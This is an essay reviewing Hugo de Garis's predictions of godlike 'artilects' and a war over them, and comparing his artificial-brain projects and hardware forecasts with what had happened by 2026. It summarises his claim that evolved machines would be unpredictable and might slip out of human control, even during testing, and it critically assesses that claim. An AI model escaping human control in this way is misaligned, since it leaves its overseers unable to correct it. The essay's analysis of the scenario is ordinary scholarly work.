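# Hugo de Garis's forecasts of artificial brains and an "artilect war", checked against events to 2026

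## What de Garis predicted from 1989 onward, and how it was received

Hugo de Garis is a retired Australian AI researcher, born in Sydney in 1947. For about two decades he tried to build "artificial brains" while warning that work like his would lead to a war killing billions of people. He studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, left Australia in his twenties, tutored mathematics in Cambridge and then worked in the computer industry in Brussels. At about 40 he went back to university there for a doctorate in AI. His field became evolvable hardware, in which circuits on reprogrammable chips are configured by mutation and selection instead of by a designer. He moved to Japan in 1992 and worked at a laboratory near Kyoto from 1993, then moved to Starlab in Brussels in 2000, Utah State University in 2001 and later Wuhan and Xiamen universities in China. His main attempts at building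 a brain were the CAM-Brain Machine in Japan and the China-Brain Project. He retired in late 2010.

He made up most of the terms in his forecasts. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. He apparently coined the word, according to World Wide Words, a site that tracks new English vocabulary. Cosmists want to build artilects and accept the risk that the machines exterminate humanity. Terrans oppose building them because of that risk, and would eventually use force to stop it. Cyborgists, or Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding machine components to their own brains.

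Gigadeath is his word for a death toll in the billions. He reaches that figure by plotting deaths in major wars, from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second, and extending the curve to the late 21st century. Three wars give little basis for a curve. Even if the curve holds, it predicts only how many people a major war would kill, not whether one will happen or what it would be about.

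### The argument

De Garis explained his reasoning at greatest length in the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), which he circulated online four years before he published the book.

De Garis started from computing power. Chips had been doubling in density every year or two since the 1960s, and he extended the trend until a single atom stores one bit. He calculated that a machine the size of an apple would then have far more capacity than the human brain. He knew the standard objection that capacity is not intelligence, and mentioned colleagues who had accused him of overlooking it.

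De Garis replies that neuroscience will supply what is missing. He predicts that molecular-scale instruments will let scientists work out how brain circuits function, and that engineers will copy each finding into their machines as it arrives. Even if the physicist Roger Penrose is right that a conscious machine takes more than computation, de Garis argues that nature assembles a thinking being from one fertilised cell, so building one is possible and science can imitate the process.

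From this he concludes that people will be able to build artilects before the 22nd century. He also thinks they will make most of the progress toward artilects without deciding to build them, because smarter household machines will sell better and neither the United States nor China can let the other have smarter weapons.

De Garis argues from his own engineering work that nobody will be able to guarantee how an artilect will treat people. He evolved his circuits by repeated mutation and testing, and usually did not try to find out how the successful ones worked. He expects anything as complicated as a brain, with its quadrillion connections, to need the same method. Engineers would then be unable to predict what an artilect will do, because they could not explain its circuits. He adds that factory tests would not solve the problem, since a machine at human level might get out of control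 during the test.

De Garis therefore sees a binary choice. Terrans believe the risk can be eliminated only by never building artilects, while Cosmists would consider stopping at the human level a "cosmic tragedy". He does not think the Cyborgs can resolve the conflict by merging with the machines, because people would convert at different speeds and Terrans would regard the early converts as artilects in human disguise. He expects the Terrans to strike first, before artilects become too strong to stop, and the Cosmists to have armed themselves in anticipation. With both sides using late-21st-century weapons, he predicts billions of deaths.

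The unpredictability step in de Garis's argument looks strong if evolution is the only workable way to build a brain, but he mostly asserts that from his own practice. The last step goes from a bitter disagreement to a world war. He does address the obvious alternative of a ban, which he expects governments to try and the most committed Cosmists to evade, but he doesn't estimate how often disputes of this kind end in war.

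[Correction to the paragraph just above: its second sentence came out garbled and in the first person. It should read: "The last step, from a bitter disagreement to a world war, is weaker, though he does have an answer to the obvious alternative of a ban: he expects governments to try one and the most committed Cosmists to evade it."]

De Garis is privately a Cosmist, but he wants to raise the alarm, so "publicly I'm Terran", as he puts it in the 2001 draft. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite. He admits that he picked the two labels to flatter the Cosmists. Because he thought near-human machines were decades off, he saw no reason to stop his own work yet, even while warning others of the danger.

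### How the forecast changed

De Garis published the first version of his forecast, *What If AI Succeeds?*, in *AI Magazine* in June 1989. He expected that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two (De Garis, 1989). He asked for a world conference on the subject.

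*The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay de Garis wrote in May 1989, gives a firmer date of 20 to 50 years ahead, or 2009 to 2039. It already describes the opposing camps, the Cosmists and the "Terras", and predicts a conflict between them on a military scale. But its tone is milder than that of his later work. He writes that hostilities between humans and artilects "cannot be excluded", that a world government might impose a moratorium, and that sending the Cosmists to a distant planet might offer a way out, though a risky one.

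*Wired* interviewed him twice in 1997. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) wrote that de Garis's scenario now had the Terrans pursue the Cosmists into space to destroy them. The planetary escape route had thus become part of the fighting.

By 2001 he called a major war "almost certain" in the second half of the century and wrote that he had looked for a way out and found none, though later in the same manuscript he called his account of the war speculation. He also expected the machines later than he had before. "True artilects won't be built within the 30-40 years I have left", he wrote, which puts them after 2031 at the earliest and probably after 2041. Part of that delay comes from a stricter definition of "artilect", which in 1989 could mean any self-modifying machine that outgrew human control but by 2001 meant one trillions of trillions of times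 more intelligent than a person.

After that, de Garis kept the same date for the war. His 2005 book places it late in the century, with billions dead, and so does *The Artilect War*, the paper he gave at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human abilities. His confidence varies within the paper. In its abstract the war "will" kill billions, a few pages later it "may" happen, and after that it is "likely". He had earlier found the Cyborg argument naïve, but he now considered the Cyborgs a possible third camp.

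De Garis later gave interviewers much the same forecast. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* places the war in the second half of the century. Its profile of him dates from when he was still writing his 2010 textbook on artificial brains. In Vice's undated interview, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he again predicts two or perhaps three camps and a major war.

### The dated claims

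De Garis's nearer-term forecasts do not fit together well. In one chapter of the 2001 draft he writes that artificial brains and artificial intelligence "will not be achieved within the next few decades". Shortly afterwards he predicts that the artificial brain industry will be "on its feet by 2010, and thriving by 2020". His allowance for primitive brains in the first decade does not resolve the conflict, because elsewhere he finds it highly likely that within 20 years artificial brains will be minding children, teaching and holding conversations in people's homes, in an industry worth about a trillion dollars a year. Yet he also doubts that machines will escape human control, which he calls the singularity, "in the next 50 years or so".

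De Garis's forecasts include both early and late dates, so each claim needs to be scored as he worded it. In the table, relative dates run from the year of writing, and a generation is 20 to 25 years, because he gave "20 to 50 years" for one or two generations.

| Claim | Where he made it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons | de Garis, 1989 article | about 2009–2014 |
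| Researchers can use that capacity in brainlike ways | de Garis, 1989 article | about 2029–2039 |
| He builds a brain of a billion artificial neurons | announced from 1993, retold in the 2001 draft | 2001 |
| Intellectuals debate the artilect vigorously | 2001 draft | 2000–2010 |
| The US and China spend billions of dollars a year on brain-building research | 2001 draft | about 2011 |
| A 15,000-module artificial brain in China | de Garis, 2008 paper | about 2012 |
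| A brain-building industry is on its feet, then thriving | 2001 draft | 2010, then 2020 |
| One bit stored on one atom | 2001 draft and 2008 paper | about 2020 |
| That industry is worth about a trillion dollars a year, with artificial brains in homes | 2001 draft | about 2021 |
| Moore's law holds for another 15 years | de Garis, 2008 paper | about 2023 |
| Molecular robots build components atom by atom | 2001 draft | 2020–2030 |
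| China passes the US in total output | 2001 draft | before 2050 |
| A global government probably exists | de Garis, 2008 paper | about 2050 |
| No singularity before this date | 2001 draft | about 2051 |
| People can build artilects | 2001 draft | by 2100 |
| A war over artilects kills billions | 2001 draft and 2008 paper | about 2050–2100 |

A claim counts as met if what he described happened by the due date, and as partly met if a substantial part of it did. It counts as missed if the date passed without it, even if it happened later. Claims with future dates are not yet due. Some claims are too vague to score because they lack a date or any test they could fail. For example, he predicted that people would be able to buy robots with artificial brains "pretty soon".

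### Reception

Journalists took to him early, and he knew how to deal with them. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European press for what he called "masculism", a men's liberation movement, and by his own count appeared in the media more than 150 times. He says the campaign taught him that he could sell a new ideology. After *Wired*, BBC News covered his brain project in January 1999, and the Discovery Channel followed in 2000. *Guinness World Records* listed his machine, and the World Economic Forum invited him to Davos as a science fellow. The BBC later put him opposite the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the *Horizon* programme "Human V2.0", with Kurzweil as the optimist. This attention shows that the media found him interesting, but it did not test his forecast.

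People closer to the subject were less enthusiastic. Finney summarised the *Wired* interview in August 1997, noted that de Garis was then working on a brain of a million neurons, and remarked that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". A literary agent found an early manuscript well written but "fantastical". De Garis had spent about a year urging the philosopher Peter Singer to write on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he could not tell where de Garis fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". That email is known only because de Garis quoted it, which is to his credit. He described himself as at least "a competent crank".

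The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the most considered early response in *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile from about 2001. He admired the brain-building machine but noted that its user had to specify the exact outputs wanted for given inputs, which suits few of the things a mind learns. He found the political forecasts "much less convincing". If another world war came, he expected religion, money and national pride to cause it. He did think the dispute between AI's supporters and detractors would be a huge part of the coming century, bound up with those older conflicts. Goertzel was not hostile to de Garis, and the two later edited a journal issue on artificial brains together.

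Two harsher remarks circulate without their original context. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an older encyclopedia entry, quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissing the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". It also quotes Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, calling it a "hellish nightmare", a phrase that appears in Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis* as well. Malcolm plainly did not believe the forecast, but Warwick's quoted words don't show whether he did.

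Other writers often used de Garis as an example of a pessimistic AI researcher. Stanford University's *ai future* (2004) cited him as a researcher who feared the results of his own work. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, interpreted de Garis's 2005 book as a religious apocalypse. De Garis had invited that reading by calling Cosmism a "scientific religion" and artilects gods. Geraci's interpretation explains much of the story's appeal, but does not settle whether the technology will arrive when de Garis predicted. There are few assessments from 2023 to 2026, although several of his predictions were due to come true just before then.

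## The artificial brains he promised and what was built, 1993 to 2010

In 1993, just after joining the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) near Kyoto, de Garis began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most neural networks then had tens or hundreds of neurons, and by his own account people laughed at him. He put the promise in the titles of *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001* (1995) and a 1996 chapter on the project, which he called CAM-Brain. The title of *An artificial brain* (1994) gave the goal as a million small networks inside a machine with a trillion cells.

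De Garis used the word "brain" in a narrow sense. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) defined an artificial brain as tens of thousands or more modules, connected according to a human design. A module is a small neural network with a single task, such as detecting a moving line. De Garis could therefore have kept his promise by building a very large set of working modules that controlled a robot, without producing anything like human thought.

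### Evolving a neural network

In a neural network, simulated neurons pass signals to one another over connections of different strengths, and changing the strengths changes what the network does. De Garis searched for useful strengths with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. For his doctorate he used 16 neurons, each connected to every neuron, including itself. With eight bits for each of the 256 connections, he could write the whole network as a string of 2,048 zeros and ones.

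The search began with perhaps 100 random bit strings, each describing a network. He built each network and let it drive a pair of simulated stick legs. He kept the strings whose legs walked farthest, copied them, flipped a few bits at random, sometimes swapped sections between two strings, and tested the new batch. After hundreds of rounds, he had a network that could make the legs walk.

He then simulated a four-legged creature called Lizzy, with a separate module for each behaviour. Lizzy switched smoothly from walking to turning when he fed the outputs of the walking module into the turning module. He also evolved detectors for the strength and frequency of a signal, and concluded that enough such modules would amount to a brain. But his computer was already slowing down with only a dozen.

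In the summer of 1992 an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a user can rewire by sending them a string of bits. He realised that he could run his genetic algorithm on that string and test each circuit at electronic speed. The idea became evolvable hardware, a field with regular conferences and its own journals by 2001.

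He still needed a neural network that would fit on such chips. He chose a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates at every clock tick according to its own state and its neighbours'. One rule might turn an orange cell brown if the four cells around it are red, yellow, blue and green. With the right rules, paths of cells grew across the grid like nerve fibres and then carried signals. The two-dimensional version took him about a year and 11,000 hand-written rules. The three-dimensional version, in which fibres could pass over one another instead of colliding, took two more years and about 60,000 rules, far too many to build into a chip.

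Felix Gers, a German student who joined de Garis for 1996, developed a much simpler model in two weeks, called CoDi ("collect and distribute"). Each CoDi cell is a cube with six growth bits, one for each face. A neuron's bits determine whether each neighbouring cell becomes part of an axon, which carries signals away from the neuron, or a dendrite, which brings them in. The fibres then spread from cell to cell for a few hundred time steps until they fill the space.

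After that, the signalling starts. A signal runs along an axon until it meets a dendrite, then follows the dendrite to its neuron. There it adds one to a counter or subtracts one, depending on which face of the neuron it enters. When the count passes a threshold, usually two, the neuron fires. The genetic algorithm works on the bits, about 91,000 per module, that place the neurons and steer the growth. Gers's model was simple enough for a chip, but each signal carried only one bit, down from eight in the older model.

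One of the first tests was exclusive-or (XOR), a logic function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. De Garis and colleagues gave each candidate circuit the four possible combinations of inputs, held each for 64 clock ticks, and awarded a point for every tick with the correct output. A perfect score was 256, but no circuit could reach it because signals need a few ticks to cross the module. With a population of 15, the best circuit after about 20 generations scored 63, 57, 56 and 64 on the four cases, or 240 in total. Of the 16 points it missed, it lost 15 before the first signals arrived and one to a stray pulse.

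The result shows that the method worked at a very modest level. Engineers can build XOR from a handful of logic gates, and de Garis and his colleagues admitted that failing at something so simple would have cast doubt on the whole approach.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

Michael Korkin, an engineer in Boulder, Colorado, contacted de Garis in 1996 and agreed to turn CoDi into hardware. His company, Genobyte, built the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) from 72 FPGAs made by the American firm Xilinx. Evolving one module could require 829 billion cell updates, which took an earlier special-purpose computer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 69 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. The CBM made about 130 billion updates a second, so it could evolve such a module in roughly six seconds, although its designers often advertised "about a second".

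De Garis gave the machine's other figures in the 2001 draft. Each module occupied a cube of 24×24×24 cells with room for about 1,000 neurons. The memory held 64,000 modules, or 75 million neurons in total. The machine cost $500,000, and by early 2001 there were four: one at ATR, two in Belgium and one that Korkin kept. The technical figures agree with those in *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis and Korkin, 2002), which gives up to 65,000 modules, 75 million neurons and 130 billion updates a second.

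De Garis had by then missed the billion neurons he had promised, and he defended himself by writing that 75 million was "only one order of magnitude off". The shortfall was slightly larger than that, at about 13-fold. More importantly, he was comparing a brain he had promised to build with the amount of memory in a machine. Such totals came from multiplying the number of module slots by the maximum number of neurons per module. In an earlier design, 32,768 slots with up to 1,152 neurons each gave 37.7 million, and doubling the slots gives 75 million. The figure assumes that somebody has evolved a module for every slot and that each module contains the maximum number of neurons.

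In the same pages, de Garis wrote that he still had no artificial brain "to show off to people" and that some journalists were getting impatient. His team had only recently started evolving single modules on the machine and had yet to build systems of ten or more modules. The chips held only one module at a time, which the machine loaded from memory, ran briefly and replaced with the next. De Garis had promised a billion-neuron brain by 2001, and he fell short by much more than a factor of 13.

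De Garis had been slow to concede that the project would fall short of a billion neurons. In the abstract of *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a talk at George Mason University, he reported circuits containing 10 million neurons and expected to reach the billion "on time". In a later talk at the university's Krasnow Institute, when the machine was due in early 1999, he called the billion the "original aim" and planned for at most 40 million. He and his colleagues wrote in December 1998 that a billion was still reachable "if we really want".

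De Garis came closer to keeping his promise of a fast machine for evolving small networks, which was partly met because the machine worked but was late. Its designers had first expected it in spring 1998 and then in early 1999. Genobyte delivered it to ATR in the first half of 1999, still with bugs, and by de Garis's account proper evolution experiments could not begin until mid-2000. But it ran at close to the planned speed and had twice the module capacity of the 1998 design.

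### Which modules evolved

Most of the published successes came from software simulations that the team ran before it had a working machine. One module was a timer that stayed silent for 30 ticks, fired for 20 and then stayed silent for another 20. It reached a perfect score in about 150 generations, and in about 50 after the team packed in more neurons. A harder version with two bursts of firing reached 96% of the maximum score. Another module fired strongly or weakly depending on a control input, and another distinguished between two regular pulse patterns.

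De Garis and his colleagues were proudest of a line-motion detector, which they compared to the cells that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in cats' visual systems. They showed the detector a line moving down a 12×12 grid, then random dots, and rewarded it for firing more at the line. Over 90 ticks, it fired 35 more times for the line than for the dots. They said they had "no idea how the circuit does what it does", and counted this as a strength of the method.

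In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) tested whether a module could reproduce an arbitrary curve. It followed the curve fairly well, but only for a limited time. They proposed dividing longer signals among several modules, each covering one slice of time, but that would use up modules quickly in a robot that had to keep moving. Once the real machine was running, de Garis reported that modules did not always evolve as his team wanted, "or even at all sometimes". He called the work a "black art", with no theory to explain why one task evolved and another did not.

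Producing these modules was also easier than designing the whole brain, because someone had to decide what each of the 64,000 should do, how to score it and which others it should connect to. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of human thought per module and calculated that 16 people could finish the job in two years. That left time to invent a task and a test for each module, but not to redo the failures or find out why thousands of circuits that nobody understood were not working together.

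### The robot kitten

The brain was supposed to control a life-sized robot kitten, first called Robokoneko and later Robokitty. The team picked a kitten partly because it would attract the media, which they hoped would bring in funding after 2001. The kitten was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera and microphones. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* described a planned radio link between the kitten and its brain, which would occupy 1.25 gigabytes of memory and which the machine would update 300 times a second.

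The team planned to evolve the kitten's movements in commercial simulation software first, rather than rely on the fast hardware alone, because testing thousands of circuits on a mechanical animal would have been too slow. De Garis and his colleagues acknowledged that this went against the reason for building the machine, but they expected few of the modules to deal with movement.

The start of work on the kitten's brain slipped from 1999 to 2000 and then to 2001. In early 2001 de Garis and Korkin expected the kitten to be "running around the lab" in about two years. Their 2002 paper, the last that de Garis published on CAM-Brain, still described its brain as a future project. There is no report that the kitten ever ran.

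### His explanations

De Garis blamed the delays mainly on circumstances. Xilinx stopped making the chip family that he and Korkin depended on. This was a setback because the chips accepted random wiring instructions without damage and could change a few connections without reloading the whole circuit, while the replacement was less suitable. Korkin spent months obtaining the remaining chips, which arrived untested, so he had to test them with one full-time assistant and a few part-timers. In Japan, de Garis's manager allowed only one person per project, apart from a one-year exception for Gers.

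These delays explain why the machine was late, but not why it fell short of the billion neurons de Garis had promised. Even if Korkin had finished on schedule, the 1998 design could store fewer than 38 million. The delays also don't explain why modules failed to evolve once the machine was running. De Garis and his colleagues had suspected a technical cause before they could test it. They had cut each signal to one bit so that the model would fit the Xilinx chips, and thought this might have limited what the modules could learn to do. The networks in his doctoral work, which used signals of eight to ten bits, had evolved remarkably well, though they had limits too. The switch to one-bit signals may have gained him speed but reduced the quality he needed.

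A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* attributes a similar complaint to unnamed critics, who thought he favoured "quantity not quality" and treated complexity as an achievement in itself. The article cites no source, but his own defence of the 75 million figure fits the complaint.

### Brussels and Utah

De Garis left ATR around the start of 2000, when about two thirds of the roughly 100 researchers in his division were also losing their positions. ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001. By then he was at Starlab, a private research laboratory, where the Brussels government had given him a million dollars to build a brain for a small robot with hundreds of behaviours. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001, before he had delivered the brain. The bankruptcy was hardly his fault, but the project had barely progressed to single modules.

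At Utah State University he planned a second-generation machine, the BM2. An American colleague had estimated that a few million dollars would pay for a machine about 1,000 times better than the CBM within about four years, by 2005. De Garis hoped to follow it with a new machine and a new brain every four or five years until he retired. According to the 2006 Wikipedia article, there was no apparent progress on the BM2, and he left Utah that year.

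The equipment he used next supports that account. For his 2008 project in China, he planned to evolve modules on a $1,500 circuit board that was 50 times faster than an ordinary PC. He had rated the CBM as equal to about 10,000 PCs. PCs had improved a great deal in between, but the board was a cheap accelerator, not the successor to the CBM he had described. His forecast of the BM2 failed, although he had always made it conditional on funding.

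### The China-Brain Project

In 2008 de Garis started again with a grant of 3 million yuan over four years. *The "China-brain" project* (2008) describes a plan to evolve about 15,000 modules one at a time and connect them into a brain that would control hundreds of a robot's behaviours. He and his co-authors put the cost of the equipment, including the robot, at $3,000 and hoped other groups would copy them.

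The project's own report places the work funded by this grant at Xiamen University. De Garis also signed his 2008 artilect paper from Xiamen as the project's director, giving the same sum and number of modules. Some accounts place the grant at Wuhan University, probably because he had held an adjunct post there since the 1990s and later taught there.

In October 2008, six months into the work, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues described a larger plan in *The China-Brain Project*, with a budget of 10.5 million yuan, a staff of about 20 and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules by the end of 2011. They had also replaced the $1,000 robot with a NAO, a walking, talking humanoid from the French company Aldebaran that cost about $20,000. One team was to give it language and another some degree of self-awareness, though the dean in charge of the self-awareness work was still deciding what it would involve.

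Their results at that stage were a few image detectors. A small colour photograph supplied 10,800 input values, too many for a network that connected every neuron to every other, so they wrote a new model, Parcone, in which each neuron connected to only some of the others. They photographed six people from five angles each. To evolve a detector for one person, they used three pictures of that person and three of each of two other people. The detector then responded strongly to the remaining pictures of that person. Other modules detected shoes and mobile phones, and the shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time.

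De Garis and his colleagues tested the face detector on new pictures, which was better evidence than a count of neurons. But two unseen photographs per person make a very small test, and a shoe does not look much like a face. They had also given up on evolving the robot's movements, the starting point of de Garis's research, and used the motion software that came with the NAO instead.

They estimated how large a brain they could run in much the same way as before. They filled a PC with dummy modules, each with about 1,000 made-up connection strengths, and found that the computer was fast enough to update tens of thousands of modules 25 times a second. They had not yet built the first real "micro-brain", of about a dozen modules, because it needed software that they intended to write in November. They planned to reach about 100 modules in the second year and would then have two years to increase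 that number at least a hundredfold.

Later publications do not report that the team succeeded. *The China Brain Project* (De Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still presented the work as a project to build China's first artificial brain. According to the publisher's description of de Garis's textbook *Artificial Brains*, published in November 2010, he "is building" that brain and expects it to have tens of thousands of modules. He retired at about the same time, with a year left on the grant. The project missed its goal of a 15,000-module brain. Its only known products are separate detectors, with no brain connecting them.

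## His forecasts for computing and AI around 2020, checked in 2026

De Garis wrote in the 2001 draft, "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed". He expected their hardware to include memory that would store one bit on each atom by about 2020.

### One bit per atom

He got that date by extending Moore's law, and he pictured an unexcited atom standing for 0 and an excited one for 1.

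Others had made the same extrapolation. Braunstein (1995), in *Computing at the atomic scale*, extended a 1988 survey of transistors and concluded that computing might reach the atomic scale within two decades. *Hardware Trends Toward Quantum Sizes* gives a date of around 2020 for one atom per bit. But the 1988 survey counted only dopants, the impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts. A transistor with one dopant atom contains many silicon atoms, so the number of dopants could fall to one long before a memory cell shrank to a single atom.

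Physicists met his forecast in the laboratory before the date he gave. In 2012, IBM researchers stored a bit on 12 iron atoms, which Communications of the ACM described as "strictly experimental" work. A team at Delft University of Technology then stored bits by sliding chlorine atoms between two positions on a copper surface. They reached 500 trillion bits per square inch, according to eWeek's *Scientists Discover Way to Store Data on Atoms*. That is about 20 times as dense as the best flash memory chip of 2026, but they had to move the atoms with the needle of a microscope, which is far too slow for a product. In 2017, IBM stored one bit on a single atom of the metal holmium, according to Spiria's *One bit, one atom*.

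De Garis was therefore right that a single atom can hold a bit. But he was writing about "mass memory chips", and he told one reader that "one bit per atom" computer memories would exist within 20 years. He was wrong about those, and we can calculate by how much.

Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a 332-layer flash chip that stores 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia and Sandisk demonstrate the world's highest-density 3D NAND flash* calls it the densest chip of its kind so far, and in August Kioxia (2026) was still working towards selling products based on it. According to imec's *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology*, the layers in such chips are about 40 nanometres apart, so 332 of them make a stack about 13 micrometres tall, with a volume of about 1.3×10⁻⁵ cubic centimetres per square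 millimetre of chip. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains around 5×10²² atoms, according to ACCU, a programmers' association. Atoms in the stack's other materials are about as close together, so each square millimetre of the chip uses roughly 6.6×10¹⁷ atoms to store its 37.6 billion bits.

That makes about 18 million atoms per bit. Getting from there to one atom per bit would take 24 more doublings.

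TechInsights' *China Does It Again*, a teardown of a Chinese drive, reports that the densest flash on sale in 2023 stored 19.8 billion bits per square millimetre. Density has nearly doubled in the three years since, and at that rate 24 doublings would take almost 80 years. This estimate is generous to de Garis, because more than half of the gain came from increasing the number of layers from 232 to 332, and every new layer adds atoms as well as bits. Imec cites a projection of about 1,000 layers and 100 billion bits per square millimetre by 2030. The stack would then be about 30 micrometres tall, and each bit would still take up some 15 million atoms, far more than de Garis forecast.

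He also wrongly expected "Avogadro machines", apple-sized objects with a trillion trillion components, within 20 years. The Kioxia chip stores two trillion bits, so one machine would need 500 billion such chips.

However, an apple-sized block as dense as Kioxia's memory layers would hold about 6×10¹⁶ bits. De Garis estimated that the human brain has a quadrillion connections, so the block could store more than 50 bits for each. His doctoral networks used only eight bits per connection. By that count, engineers can already match the brain's storage with memory millions of times less dense than he predicted.

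Two of his other hardware forecasts did better. In 1989 de Garis expected that within a generation, or by about 2014, computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones. IBM researchers met that forecast in 2012 by simulating about 530 billion very simple neurons on a supercomputer, against roughly 86 billion in a human brain. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time, but he had specified only the number of neurons. His 2008 forecast that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years was partly met. Chipmakers kept fitting more transistors on a chip, but clock speeds had already levelled off in the mid-2000s, and he had counted speed as part of the law.

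### Heat and molecular robots

De Garis knew that a block packed with atomic components would have a heat problem. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit always releases some heat, and ordinary circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so information has been lost.

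The minimum heat is only about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased at room temperature. But if each component of an Avogadro machine erased a billion bits a second, the machine would give off about three trillion watts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. De Garis correctly wrote that such a circuit would explode.

His answer was reversible computing, which uses gates with as many outputs as inputs, so that the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and runs backwards to its starting state without erasing anything, which takes twice as long. De Garis considered this one of the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century because it would let engineers build circuits of any size as solid blocks instead of flat chips.

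De Garis overstated the case by calling reversible circuits "heatless". A real circuit approaches zero heat only as it runs more and more slowly, and correcting errors means erasing bits, which releases heat. Commercial processors still use irreversible gates. He called the switch to reversible gates inevitable but gave no date, so the claim is too vague to score. Memory makers have stacked 332 layers without reversible gates, because a flash chip limits its heat by reading or writing only a small part of its memory at once.

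He was counting on nanotechnology to build atomic circuits. He expected that by 2020–2030 molecular robots, or "assemblers", would follow coded instructions to put components together one atom at a time. For larger objects he preferred to imitate how embryos grow, with artificial DNA evolved until it grew into the right shape. Chemists have made molecules that carry out simple assembly steps, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The forecast has four years left, but with no prototype it will probably fail. Elsewhere in the draft he wrote that nanotechnology would "probably" arrive within 20 years, and that forecast has already failed.

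### The asteroid and the quantum register

De Garis's largest numbers come from an imagined computer made out of an asteroid, with 10⁴⁰ atoms that each store one bit. He estimated that the human brain has 10¹⁰ neurons and allowed a trillion bits to simulate each one, which he admitted might be overkill. Simulating a brain would then take 10²² bits, so the asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ simulated brains.

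The division is correct, and his figure of 10⁴⁰ atoms is low for an asteroid he described as hundreds of kilometres across. That many atoms of rock would measure only six or seven kilometres across.

De Garis mistakes room for 10¹⁸ brains for intelligence. A stored bit does nothing until a circuit reads it and combines it with others, and his calculation measures only storage capacity, not how fast anyone can use what is stored. It also depends on somebody knowing what to write in the 10²² bits for even one brain.

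De Garis's argument about speed also overlooks the distance signals must travel. He wrote that an artilect would think a million times faster than a person because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. But light takes about a thousandth of a second to cross 300 kilometres, about as long as a fast nerve signal takes to cross a human brain. The asteroid as a whole therefore could not coordinate itself any faster than a brain does, although small regions of it could think very quickly.

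He then raised these figures to account for quantum computing. An ordinary register of N bits holds one of 2^N possible strings of zeros and ones, while a quantum register can be in a combination of all of them at once. De Garis concluded that a quantum computer could test every string in a single step. This multiplied his figure for the asteroid by 2 to the power 10⁴⁰, and he wrote that his earlier estimates had been "astronomically TOO SMALL".

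A quantum computer does act on the whole combination in one step, but measuring the register gives just one string of N bits, chosen at random according to weights attached to the strings, and the rest is lost. To be useful, an algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. Mathematicians know how to do that for certain problems with a helpful structure, such as factoring large numbers. For a plain search through all the strings, the best possible quantum method takes about 2^(N/2) steps. With 40 bits, an ordinary computer might have to check a trillion strings, while a quantum computer would need about a million steps, not the single step de Garis had promised.

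De Garis said that working quantum computers were "only a question of time". When he wrote, the largest had seven quantum bits. IBM announced a chip with more than 1,000 in 2023, and several companies now rent out quantum computers over the internet, although AI developers still train their models on ordinary chips. He was right about the direction, but he gave no date, so the claim is too vague to score.

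### The growth that mattered

Chips improved more slowly than de Garis had hoped, but AI companies made up for it by buying enormous numbers of them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. It increased about 10,000-fold over six years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it eightfold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

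Most of this fivefold annual growth in computation came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more AI chip performance each year, while the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold. Together, these imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed rate. The hardware is far larger than the apple-sized machine de Garis pictured. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of electrical power.

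### Homes, markets and brain scans

De Garis thought it highly likely that artificial brains would be cleaning homes, minding children and talking with people by about 2021. By then millions of households had robot vacuum cleaners and speakers that answered questions, so the forecast was partly met. But conversation with machines was poor until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and parents still do not leave their children with robots.

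He wrongly forecast a brain-building industry worth about a trillion dollars a year by the same date. AI has since reached that scale in capital spending, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts at close to $1 trillion a year. But this is spending on chips and buildings, not sales, and it reached that level about five years late. The boom is also very recent. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

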